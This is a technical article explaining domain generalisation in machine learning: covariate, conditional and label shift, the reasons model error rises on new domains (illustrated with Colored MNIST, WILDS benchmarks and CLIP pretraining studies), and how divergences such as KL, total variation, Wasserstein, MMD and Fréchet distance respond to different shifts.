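# Domain generalisation and distances between distributions: explaining why models fail on new domains

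## Domains, error and the kinds of distribution shift

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns to recognise dogs from cartoons, sketches and paintings and then has to recognise them in photographs. Models often do badly at this. In an influential early test, Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to recognise people in Caltech101, a standard collection of images. It was right 99.6% of the time on other Caltech101 images but 11.8% of the time on LabelMe, a different collection, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) recount in their survey *Domain Generalization*.

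An obvious explanation for a model's failure on a new domain is that the new data are too far from the training data. Statisticians have many ways to measure the distance between two probability distributions. Whether such a distance predicts how much the model's error will rise depends heavily on what differs between the distributions, so the terms need careful definition.

### Domains and error

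A domain is a joint distribution P(X,Y) over inputs X, such as photographs, and labels Y, such as the name of the animal in each photograph. It gives a probability to every combination of input and label. In practice, a domain is a source of data, such as a hospital, a camera or a patient. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark built from real-world cases, treats each camera trap (a motion-triggered camera that ecologists leave in the wild) as a domain. The model has to tell 182 species apart, and no trap's photographs appear in both the training and test sets. *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation* (2024) reports 243 source traps and 48 target traps in this data set, and three source hospitals and one target hospital in the benchmark's collection of tissue images.

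A domain includes the labels as well as the inputs. Photographs from two cameras could be identical and still belong to different domains if the people who labelled them followed different rules.

A classifier h takes an input and returns a predicted label. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake, and the risk of h in a domain P is its expected loss there:

R_P(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], with (X,Y) drawn from P.

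If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. The source error is the risk in the domain that supplies the training data, and the target error is the risk in the domain where the model is used. To explain why a model fails on a new domain, we have to explain why the target error is higher than the source error.

Nobody can compute a risk exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. What people have is a sample of n labelled examples, and ordinary training picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on that sample:

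ĥ = the h that minimises (1/n) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. With several source domains, ERM pools their data and treats them as if they came from a single domain, without taking the target into account. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, cite several studies that found pooled ERM hard to beat on the usual benchmarks. ERM is well justified when new data come from the same distribution as the old, because with enough examples, the average loss of any one classifier on the sample comes close to its source error.

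### What the learner sees of the target

In domain adaptation, a related but easier problem than domain generalisation, the learner trains on labelled source data together with some data from the target domain. The target data are usually unlabelled; *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) allows for versions with a few labels but focuses on the version with none. In domain generalisation, the learner trains only on the source domains and sees target inputs only at test time. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares the two problems in this way.

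With unlabelled target data, one can at least measure the distance between the source and target inputs before using the model. In domain generalisation, no target data are available until it is too late to retrain, so this distance cannot be measured before then.

Domain generalisation came out of a medical problem. In 2011 Blanchard and colleagues wanted to automate the sorting of cells in patients' blood samples, a slow job that takes an expert. Each patient is a separate domain. A classifier trained on past patients did poorly on new ones, and collecting data from every future patient in advance was impractical. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the original formulation let the classifier use the new patient's whole batch of unlabelled cells at test time to adjust its predictions. Most later work dropped this and requires the classifier to make each prediction from a single input alone.

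Success can also be defined in more than one way. Zhu and colleagues assume that each domain is drawn at random and aim for low expected error on the next one, whereas adaptation aims for low error on one particular target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) instead aims to minimise risk in the worst of a large set of possible domains. A model with low expected error across hospitals can still be useless at one of them.

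By either standard, success requires an assumption about how the target relates to the sources, because source data would be no guide to a target that could be any distribution. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that without target data, one has to assume that something stays the same across domains, and that methods differ in what they assume.

### Three kinds of shift

A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

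P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y).

P(X) describes which inputs occur, and P(Y|X) describes how likely each label is for a given input. P(Y) gives the proportions of the labels, and P(X|Y) describes what the inputs with a given label look like. The joint distribution P(X,Y) equals both P(X)P(Y|X) and P(Y)P(X|Y). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify kinds of shift by which of these four distributions change between training and use.

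**Covariate shift** means that P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. González and colleagues give the example of a model that tracks positive and negative opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Longer tweets became common, so the inputs changed, but a given text was as positive or negative as before.

**Conditional shift** means that P(Y|X) changes, so the same input can have different labels in different domains. People disagree about which sentences are offensive, so Zhu and colleagues treat each annotator as a domain. When two annotators label the same sentences differently, unlabelled target data do not help, because the sentences are identical in both domains.

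**Label shift** means that P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) is motivated by medical diagnosis, where diseases (Y) cause symptoms (X). In winter more patients have flu, but flu causes the same symptoms as in summer.

These definitions overlap, as some made-up numbers for the flu case show. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a cough, and 10% of patients without flu do. In summer 5% of a clinic's patients have flu, so 13.5% of all patients cough and a coughing patient has flu with probability 0.04/0.135, about 30%. In winter 30% have flu and 31% cough, so the probability is 0.24/0.31, about 77%. P(Y|X) has more than doubled, although coughing is as common as before among patients with flu and among those without it. So label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too, but it differs from other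 changes in P(Y|X) because P(X|Y) stays the same. González and colleagues also describe an overlap with covariate shift. If the inputs of the two classes never coincide, a change in the class proportions alters P(X) but leaves both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged, so it is both covariate shift and label shift.

The data often can't settle which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the clinic has diagnoses from summer, but in winter it knows only that the share of patients with a cough has risen from 13.5% to 31%. Under label shift, that rise implies that 30% of patients have flu. Under covariate shift, the probability of flu is still 30% for a patient with a cough and about 1% for a patient without one, which implies that only about 10% of patients have flu. Both assumptions fit everything the clinic has observed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under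 its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of shift.

Real domains rarely differ by only one kind of shift. *WILDS* lists changes between camera traps in lighting, colour, camera angle, background and vegetation, and also in how often each animal appears. The changes in appearance look like covariate shift, and the change in animal frequency looks like label shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions, partly because they are easy to compute with, but that critics have found neither sufficient on its own for common adaptation tasks. The paper studies a kind of shift that arises when one follows the other.

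The names for these shifts vary between papers. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", "target shift" and "global drift", among other names. Many authors call conditional shift "concept shift", and Zhu and colleagues call it "posterior drift". *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications* (2023), however, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y) and "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X). The safest way to tell which shift a paper means is to look for the formula.

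### The colour-and-shape example

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, an artificial problem in which the change between domains is known exactly. They took MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1. Then they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that even perfect digit recognition would give the right label only 75% of the time. Finally, they coloured every image red or green. The colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the target.

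Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, threw away the pictures and kept two bits, one for shape and one for colour. That version is small enough to work out by hand:

- The label is 0 or 1 with equal chance in every domain.
- Shape matches the label 75% of the time in every domain.
- Colour matches the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two source domains, which makes 85% when they are pooled in equal parts, and 10% of the time in the target.
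- Given the label, shape and colour are independent.

There are only four possible inputs, so the whole of each domain fits in a table. "Source" here means the pooled source data.

| Shape | Colour | Share of inputs, source | Share of inputs, target | Chance that the label is 1, source | Chance that the label is 1, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 33.75% | 15% | 94.4% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 16.25% | 35% | 34.6% | 96.4% |
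| 0 | 1 | 16.25% | 35% | 65.4% | 3.6% |
| 0 | 0 | 33.75% | 15% | 5.6% | 75.0% |

In the first row for the source, shape and colour are both 1, which can happen in two ways. Either the label is 1 and both bits match it, with probability 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.31875, or the label is 0 and neither bit matches, with probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.01875. The total probability is 0.3375, and the label is 1 in 94.4% of these cases.

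P(Y) is the same in both domains, so this is not label shift. P(X) changes, since shape and colour mostly agree in the source and mostly disagree in the target. P(Y|X) also changes sharply, which rules out covariate shift and makes this a case of conditional shift. The example shows this kind of failure clearly, but the shift in most image benchmarks is milder. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz included Colored MNIST among the seven data sets of their testbed, and they remark that in the other six the domain changes the images but probably doesn't affect which label an image should have.

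Suppose one classifier predicts that the label equals the colour, and another predicts that it equals the shape. The colour classifier is wrong 10% of the time in one source domain and 20% in the other, so its error on the pooled source data is 15%, but in the target it is wrong 90% of the time. The shape classifier is wrong 25% of the time in every domain. ERM selects the colour classifier because its pooled error is lower. Kamath and colleagues derived the ERM solution for a model that can use both bits and found that its decisions still follow colour, so it is also wrong 90% of the time in the target.

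Real networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on the coloured digits with ERM, and it reached 87.4% accuracy on the source domains and 17.1% on the target. The target figure is a little better than the 10% that colour alone would give, so the network presumably used shape to some extent. A network given the same images in greyscale reached 73.5% on the source domains and 73.0% on the target.

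Between the same two domains, the colour classifier's error rises by 75 percentage points, while the shape classifier's error does not rise. Counting the red and green images would not reveal the change, because each colour makes up half of the images in both domains. Can a distance between the domains explain the rise in the colour classifier's error, or predict it before anyone has labelled data from the target?

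## Why error rises on a new domain

Covariate shift, conditional shift and label shift describe how the data change, but they don't by themselves explain a model's errors. The same shift can sharply raise one classifier's error and leave another's unchanged, as in the colour-and-shape example. Error on a new domain can rise for at least five reasons, and several often apply at once.

Part of a gap in accuracy may also arise because the new domain is harder, regardless of any shift. *WILDS* gives the example of finding heads of wheat in photographs of fields, where densely packed wheat is difficult for any model, even one trained on those fields. To allow for this, *WILDS* compares two models on the same photographs from new countries. The model trained only on the source countries scored 49.6%, and the one whose training data included some images from the new countries scored 63.3%, so about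 14 points of the loss came from the shift.

### Features that work only in the training domains

ERM uses any feature that lowers the average loss on the source data, including features that are linked to the label only because of where the data was collected. Such a link is called a spurious correlation, and relying on it is called shortcut learning. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well by classifying the landscape but then fail on a cow photographed on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports roughly this test on a commercial recognition system. The system correctly tagged a cow in an alpine pasture, but its top five tags for each of two pictures of cows on a beach did not include "cow". The tags for one picture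 included "mammal", and those for the other named no animal.

The colour-and-shape example shows why ERM takes the shortcut. Shape and colour agree on 67.5% of source images, and there the colour classifier and the shape classifier give the same answer. Only the other 32.5% matter for the choice between them:

- Colour is right and shape is wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125.
- Shape is right and colour is wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125.

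When colour and shape disagree in the training data, colour is right 65% of the time (0.2125/0.325), and ERM follows colour. In the target domain, colour is right and shape wrong in 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025 of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong in 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675. The two disagree in 70% of the target images, and colour is right in under 4% of those disagreements.

ERM is working correctly here. It would switch to shape only if colour matched the label less than 75% of the time in the pooled source data, and more images from the same two domains won't change that. Colour is more reliable in one source domain than in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. This difference is a warning sign, but Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling and shuffling the data discards it.

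Tumour detection is probably the best-studied real case. The *WILDS* version of the Camelyon17 data set contains small patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to decide whether the centre of each patch contains a tumour. In 2020 the benchmark's ERM model was right 93.2% of the time on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at a hospital it had not trained on. Half the patches contain tumours at every hospital, so a change in label proportions can't explain the drop. The main suspected cause is colour, because laboratories stain tissue before photographing it and their stains differ. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) plotted the colours of tumour patches and normal patches separately and found that, within the training hospitals, a model could predict the label from a threshold on average colour. This shows that the networks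 could have used colour as a shortcut, but not how much they did. The same paper notes that hospitals also treat patients at different stages of cancer, which changes the shape of the cells.

The problem has not gone away. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) retrained the benchmark's standard network on data from three of the hospitals. The network scored 96.6% on held-out patches from those hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% on patches from the other two.

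When a network relies on colour, it may have lost the information about shape, or it may have kept that information without using it. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these cases by splitting the network into a feature extractor, which computes the representation, and a simple classifier on top. The paper keeps the extractor fixed and compares the target error of three classifiers: the original, one refitted on the target domain, and one fitted on the source and target domains together.

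In the colour-and-shape example, a network whose representation keeps both bits would have a target error of 10% with a classifier refitted on the target, 25% with one fitted on all three domains, and 90% with its original classifier. The refitted classifier reverses the colour, while the one fitted on all three domains follows shape, because colour matches the label in only 60% of cases on average. A network that kept only colour would have errors of 10%, 90% and 90%. Both networks' original classifiers fail equally badly in the target, but fitting a new one on all three domains would lower the error only for the network that kept shape.

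### Inputs that the training data did not cover

Error can also rise when every feature keeps its meaning, because some target inputs may lie outside the support of the source distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that can occur under it. A classifier's answers on those inputs don't affect its source error, so training does nothing to correct them. Arjovsky and colleagues remark that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs that the training domains don't cover.

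Sparse coverage causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the source and 30% of the target, and a classifier gets half of them wrong. These photographs add half a percentage point to its source error and 15 points to its target error. This is a pure case of covariate shift. It differs from the colour-and-shape example, where all four inputs are common in both domains.

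Beery and colleagues designed their camera-trap study to isolate the effect of a new location. They chose 20 cameras in the American Southwest, close enough together that the same species lived around them. They trained on images from ten locations, kept one for validation and tested on the other nine. As a baseline, they also tested on images taken at the ten training locations on different days from the training images. A network misclassified 19.06% of animal images from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so Beery and colleagues doubt that it explains the difference.

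Cropping each image to a box around the animal, which removes most of the background, reduced error to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. The gap between them halved from 22 points to 11, which suggests that unfamiliar backgrounds cause much of the rise in error. But error was still more than twice as high at new locations, so something else changed as well. Cropping does not remove differences in lighting, camera angle or the animal's distance from the camera.

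Training on more cameras has not solved the loss of accuracy at new locations. *WILDS* trained models on over 200 camera traps and scored them by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and gives every species equal weight. The score was 47.0 at familiar traps and 31.0 at new ones. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared photographs from Japanese farmland and forest, still describes the loss of accuracy at new locations as a central challenge.

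### A different labelling rule

Sometimes the inputs are familiar but the people labelling them apply a different standard. Suppose two annotators label the same sentences as offensive or inoffensive and disagree on 20% of them. Any classifier is wrong about each disputed sentence according to one of the annotators, so its error rates on the two sets of labels add up to at least 20%. A classifier with 5% error on the first annotator's labels has at least 15% error on the second's, and fitting the first annotator more closely raises that minimum.

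This is worse than a spurious correlation. In the colour-and-shape example, a model could use shape instead, which works equally well everywhere. Here no feature of the sentence does, because the sentence contains no information about who will label it.

How often P(Y|X) changes between domains depends on where the labels come from. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that it should be fairly stable when several people look at each image and settle on a label. They expect it to be less stable when the label comes from outside the input, for example when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result.

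Star ratings are a real example of standards that plausibly differ between people. In the Amazon data in *WILDS*, the model predicts star ratings from the text of reviews by people who are not in the training data. One reviewer gives some shoes five stars despite complaining that the colour fades very quickly, while another gives a product four stars when the only complaint is that it tilts forward a little. The model's accuracy was 71.9% on average but 53.8% for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. This 18-point gap is weak evidence that reviewers' standards differ, because some reviews are hard to rate by any standard, and accuracy for the worst-served tenth of reviewers would be below average even if everyone used the same standard.

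### Different proportions of labels or groups

A fixed classifier's error is a weighted average of its errors on different groups of inputs:

R(h) = Σ w_g R_g(h),

where w_g is the share of group g and R_g(h) is the classifier's error within that group. If the shares change, the error can rise even though the classifier does exactly as well on each group as before.

The groups can be the labels themselves. Take the clinic from the previous section, where 80% of patients with flu have a cough and 10% of the others do. In summer, when 5% of patients have flu, even a patient with a cough probably doesn't have it, so the best classifier predicts "no flu" for everybody and is wrong 5% of the time. In winter, when 30% of patients have flu, the same classifier is wrong 30% of the time. Predicting flu for only the patients with a cough would lower the winter error to 13%, but it would raise the summer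 error to 10.5%.

The CivilComments data set provides a real example with social groups. The model has to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and *WILDS* groups the comments by whether they mention any of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black. The ERM model classified 92.2% of all comments correctly. *WILDS* also reports its accuracy separately for toxic and non-toxic comments mentioning each identity, and the lowest of these figures was 56.0%. If most comments on a website came from the group with the lowest accuracy, overall accuracy would drop towards 56%, even with no new kinds of comment.

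The small share of such comments in the training data was probably part of the cause. A training method that gives more weight to the group with the highest loss raised the lowest figure to 70.0%. A spurious correlation probably contributed too, since earlier research had found that classifiers learn to treat mentions of certain groups as a sign of toxicity.

### Models that fit equally well and differ elsewhere

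So far, ERM has had a single best solution, but often several models fit the source data equally well. If colour in the colour-and-shape example matched the label 75% of the time in the source, as often as shape does, the colour classifier and the shape classifier would both have a source error of 25%, and no amount of source data would separate them. If colour still matched the label 10% of the time in the target, the colour classifier would have an error of 90% there and the shape classifier 25%. Researchers call this underspecification. The training problem doesn't contain enough information to determine how the model behaves elsewhere, so the outcome depends on incidental things such as the network's design or its random starting weights.

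*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) trained many kinds of network on the tumour data, from different random starting points. Among those that were right 95% of the time at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. In *WILDS*, accuracy at the new hospital also varied between training runs of the same design, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. This is weaker evidence than the comparison in *Accuracy on the Line*, which holds accuracy at the training hospitals fixed, because in *WILDS* that accuracy also varied, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points.

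Underspecification also limits what a distance can explain. A distance between the images of two hospitals does not depend on the model, so it cannot explain why one network kept its 95% accuracy and another dropped to 50%. A distance computed on each network's own representation could in principle explain the difference, because it would vary between networks.

### What large-scale pretraining changed

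The classic experiments rely on the researcher controlling what the model has trained on. This became difficult once researchers started with models pretrained on images from the web. The usual starting point is CLIP, which learned to match images with their captions from hundreds of millions of pairs. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog", which researchers call zero-shot classification. Fine-tuning then trains it further on the source domains.

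CLIP did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other images that had counted as unseen domains, but it was trained on images from the web, where sketches and paintings are common. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, set out to measure how much of CLIP's success came from training on such images. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, their word for drawings, paintings and the like. They used the classifier to extract 57 million photographs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They then trained one CLIP model on these photographs and another on 57 million images chosen at random from LAION.

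| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| Photographs, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| Random sample of the collection | 36.99% | 39.58% |

The model trained without renditions lost more than half its accuracy on them, although it was slightly better than the random-sample model on photographs. Stray photographs had been removed from the test sets beforehand. Some ability carried over from photographs to renditions, but much less than people had assumed.

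In an earlier study, Mayilvahanan and some of his colleagues deleted near-duplicates of the test images from the web data, and CLIP still did well. The later study found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model seems to need familiarity with the style rather than with the particular picture. The experiment stopped at 57 million images, far fewer than the largest models train on, but the relative loss was about the same at every size from 4 million upwards.

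The source domains used to fine-tune a pretrained model are only a small part of the data it has trained on. Its error can therefore stay low on a target domain far from those sources if the pretraining data covered that target.

Resemblance to the pretraining data also explains only part of the error. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) studied five data sets from DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's testbed for comparing training methods. They found that a target image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in the pretraining data predicted accuracy only weakly. Alignment, meaning how closely the pretrained model matched the image with the text of its correct label before any fine-tuning, predicted accuracy much better. CLIPood, one of the strongest methods for fine-tuning CLIP, correctly classified 84.7% of well-aligned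 images and 57.1% of poorly aligned ones.

I would be careful with that difference of 28 points.

A model trained on data from all the domains, including the target, scored 91.0% on the well-aligned images and 75.8% on the others, so about 15 points of the gap reflect images that are harder for any model. Computing alignment also requires the correct label, so it can explain a failure afterwards but can't be computed for unlabelled images from a new domain.

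Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested it on 33 other data sets. They scored each data set's distance from ImageNet by averaging two measures, one based on the images and the other on the class names. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on data sets with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.756 between score and performance. The correlation was only −0.099 for the image measure alone, against −0.608 for the class names. How unusual the images looked therefore predicted almost nothing by itself, and much of the difficulty came from unfamiliar categories.

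Son and colleagues also tried to make CLIP forget DomainNet, a collection that includes clip art, sketches and paintings. They trained it until its representations of DomainNet images were hard to distinguish from its representations of random noise, while also training it on ordinary captioned images to preserve its other abilities. Its average zero-shot accuracy on the 33 data sets, which did not include DomainNet, fell from 51.1% to 45.5%. Training on the captioned images alone lowered it to 49.7%, so the forgetting accounts for about four points. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by a similar margin, which suggests some general damage besides the loss of familiarity with particular styles. Fine-tuning the altered model on ImageNet then raised its accuracy there from 48.8% to 69.8%, but its average on the 33 data sets fell further, to 43.6%.

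Camera-trap photographs remain difficult even for pretrained models. On TerraIncognita, a benchmark of these photographs, Teterwak and colleagues measured 58.5% accuracy for CLIPood at new locations, against 92.4% for a model trained on images from every location. Poor alignment explains only some of this gap, because CLIPood was still 30 points behind on the well-aligned photographs alone.

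## Distances between two distributions and what each detects

A distance between distributions reduces the difference between two domains to one number, which is zero when the domains match. Distributions can differ in many ways, and distances vary in which differences they respond to, so two domains can be close by one distance and as far apart as possible by another.

Most distances used in research on domain shift belong to one of two families. The f-divergences compare how probable each input is under the two distributions. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) compare the averages of functions under the two distributions. In the formulas below, P and Q are any two distributions, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities (or densities) they assign to x. x can be an input, a network's features, or an input together with its label, and this choice can matter more than the choice of formula.

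### f-divergences

An f-divergence takes the ratio of p(x) to q(x) at every x, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result under Q:

D_f(P,Q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)).

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The best-known member of the family is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, for which f(t) = t log t:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)).

KL(P‖Q) is not symmetric, and it is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to something that has probability zero under Q. Suppose all the source photographs show daytime scenes. Half the target photographs look like them, and the other half show night scenes. KL(target‖source) is infinite, because night scenes have probability zero in the source. KL(source‖target) is only log 2, or 0.69, because each daytime scene is half as likely in the target. An infinite value is a useful warning that the target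 contains inputs the training data did not cover. But it would be infinite even if only one target photograph in a million showed a night scene, so it is a poor guide to how much the error will rise.

For normal distributions there is an exact formula, which Banerjee, Thakur and Gupta (2026), in *Human knowledge integrated multi-modal learning for single source domain generalization*, use to discuss gaps between medical data sets:

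KL(P‖Q) = ½ [log(det Σ_Q / det Σ_P) − k + tr(Σ_Q⁻¹ Σ_P) + (μ_Q − μ_P)ᵀ Σ_Q⁻¹ (μ_Q − μ_P)],

where μ is a mean, Σ a covariance matrix and k the number of dimensions. In one dimension with both variances equal to 1, only the last term remains, and KL is half the squared difference between the means. It is 0.5 for means 1 apart and 2 for means 2 apart. Two steps of 1 therefore add up to 1, while the same move in a single step comes to 2. A true distance obeys the triangle inequality, by which a direct route is never longer than a detour, and KL doesn't. Banerjee and colleagues consider KL values unfit for comparing one gap with another, and they use the Mahalanobis distance instead, which is closely related to the last term of the formula.

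The Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry and the infinite values by comparing each distribution with their average, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

M gives positive probability wherever P or Q does, so neither term can be infinite. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 to 1 bit. It is the average information that one random draw carries about which of the two distributions it came from.

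Total variation distance uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives

TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Total variation equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, and this difference is attained on the set where p(x) > q(x). It is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means no overlap. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) leaves out the factor of a half, so its version runs from 0 to 2.

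Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The input-label pairs that a classifier gets wrong form an event, so if the total variation between two joint distributions is 0.1, no classifier's error can differ between them by more than 10 percentage points. Mohri proves a version of this bound in *Domain Adaptation* for domains that share a labelling rule, then asks whether it is informative. The bound is often uninformative because the event with the largest difference may have nothing to do with the classifier's mistakes. The HΔH-divergence is restricted to events on which two classifiers in a given class disagree.

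All f-divergences ignore how similar inputs are to one another, because they depend on the probabilities p(x) and q(x) but not on where x lies. If every target image were a slightly brighter copy of a source image, and none exactly matched any source image, total variation would be 1, the same as if the target contained only pictures of something else.

### Integral probability metrics

An IPM starts from a class G of functions and finds the function in it whose average differs most between the two distributions:

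IPM(P,Q) = sup over g in G of |E_P[g(X)] − E_Q[g(X)]|.

*Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) lists the well-known distances that this formula gives for different classes G, and extends the formula to sets of distributions. If G contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the formula gives total variation again, because the best g is 1 where p(x) > q(x) and 0 elsewhere. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that total variation is the only non-trivial distance that belongs to both families.

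A smaller class G gives a distance that is easier to estimate but can miss some differences. The class also determines for which models the distance bounds the change in average loss. If a model's loss, as a function of the input and label, belongs to G, then by definition its average loss can't differ between the domains by more than the IPM.

For the Wasserstein distance, G contains the functions whose value changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between inputs. An equivalent definition is more intuitive. Picture P and Q as two ways of heaping the same amount of earth. A coupling is a plan for moving the earth from the first arrangement to the second, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the best plan:

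W₁(P,Q) = inf over couplings of E[distance(X,Y)], with X from P and Y from Q.

In one dimension the best plan keeps the points in order, so the Wasserstein distance between two samples of the same size is the average gap after sorting both and pairing the smallest with the smallest and so on. The distance is symmetric, and it is finite as long as the average distance of each distribution from a fixed point is finite. It gives little weight to small movements, however common they are. A network can change its answer after a very small change in the pixels, so its error can rise a lot even when the Wasserstein distance between two sets of images is tiny. The bound on the loss doesn't help here, because the network's loss changes too steeply to belong to G.

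Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, relies on a kernel, which is a function k(x,y) that scores how similar two inputs are. The usual one is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x,y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. A kernel defines a space of functions, roughly the weighted sums of its bumps, and G is the unit ball of that space. This sounds abstract, but Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that the search over functions has an exact solution:

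MMD²(P,Q) = E[k(X,X′)] + E[k(Y,Y′)] − 2 E[k(X,Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ from Q. The squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within P, plus the average similarity within Q, minus twice the average similarity across the two. If the distributions are the same, draws from different domains are as similar as draws from one domain, and the result is zero.

MMD is symmetric, and it is finite if the kernel is bounded. The kernel determines which differences MMD ignores. A linear kernel compares only the means of P and Q. A polynomial kernel of degree two can't separate distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails. Some kernels, including the Gaussian, are characteristic, meaning MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation* (Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke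 and Szabó, 2026) states that MMD is a metric if the kernel is characteristic, and only then.

MMD also has the practical advantage that its witness function, the function that achieves the largest difference, is easy to compute and shows where the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues plotted it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with equal means and variances. It was positive where the normal density was higher, and negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace density was higher.

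### The Fréchet distance

Researchers who work with images often fit a normal distribution to the features of each data set and measure the distance between the two fits. This is the Fréchet distance, and in practice people report its square:

FD² = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + tr[Σ_P + Σ_Q − 2(Σ_P^½ Σ_Q Σ_P^½)^½].

*Statistical optimal transport* (2024) derives the same formula as the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions, in the version that averages squared distances moved, so the formula is exact if the features are normal. It is symmetric, is finite whenever the variances are, and depends only on means and covariances. A fair coin toss that gives +1 or −1 has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard normal distribution, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0 even though their total variation distance is 1.

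### The same shifts on different scales

The table below applies each distance to four simple shifts. Two move the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, first by 1 and then by 4. The other two move a point mass, a distribution with all its probability on one value, by 0.1 and by 10. MMD uses a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1.

| Distance | Normals 1 apart | Normals 4 apart | Point masses 0.1 apart | Point masses 10 apart |
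|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | 0.5 | 8 | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon (bits) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Wasserstein | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Squared MMD | 0.18 | 1.07 | 0.01 | 2.00 |
| Squared Fréchet | 1 | 16 | 0.01 | 100 |

The MMD figures for the normals come from the formula. Two draws from the same normal have an average similarity of 1/√3, or 0.577. One draw from each of two normals with means d apart gives an average similarity of 0.577 × exp(−d²/6), which is 0.489 when d is 1. The squared MMD is then 0.577 + 0.577 − 2 × 0.489, or about 0.18.

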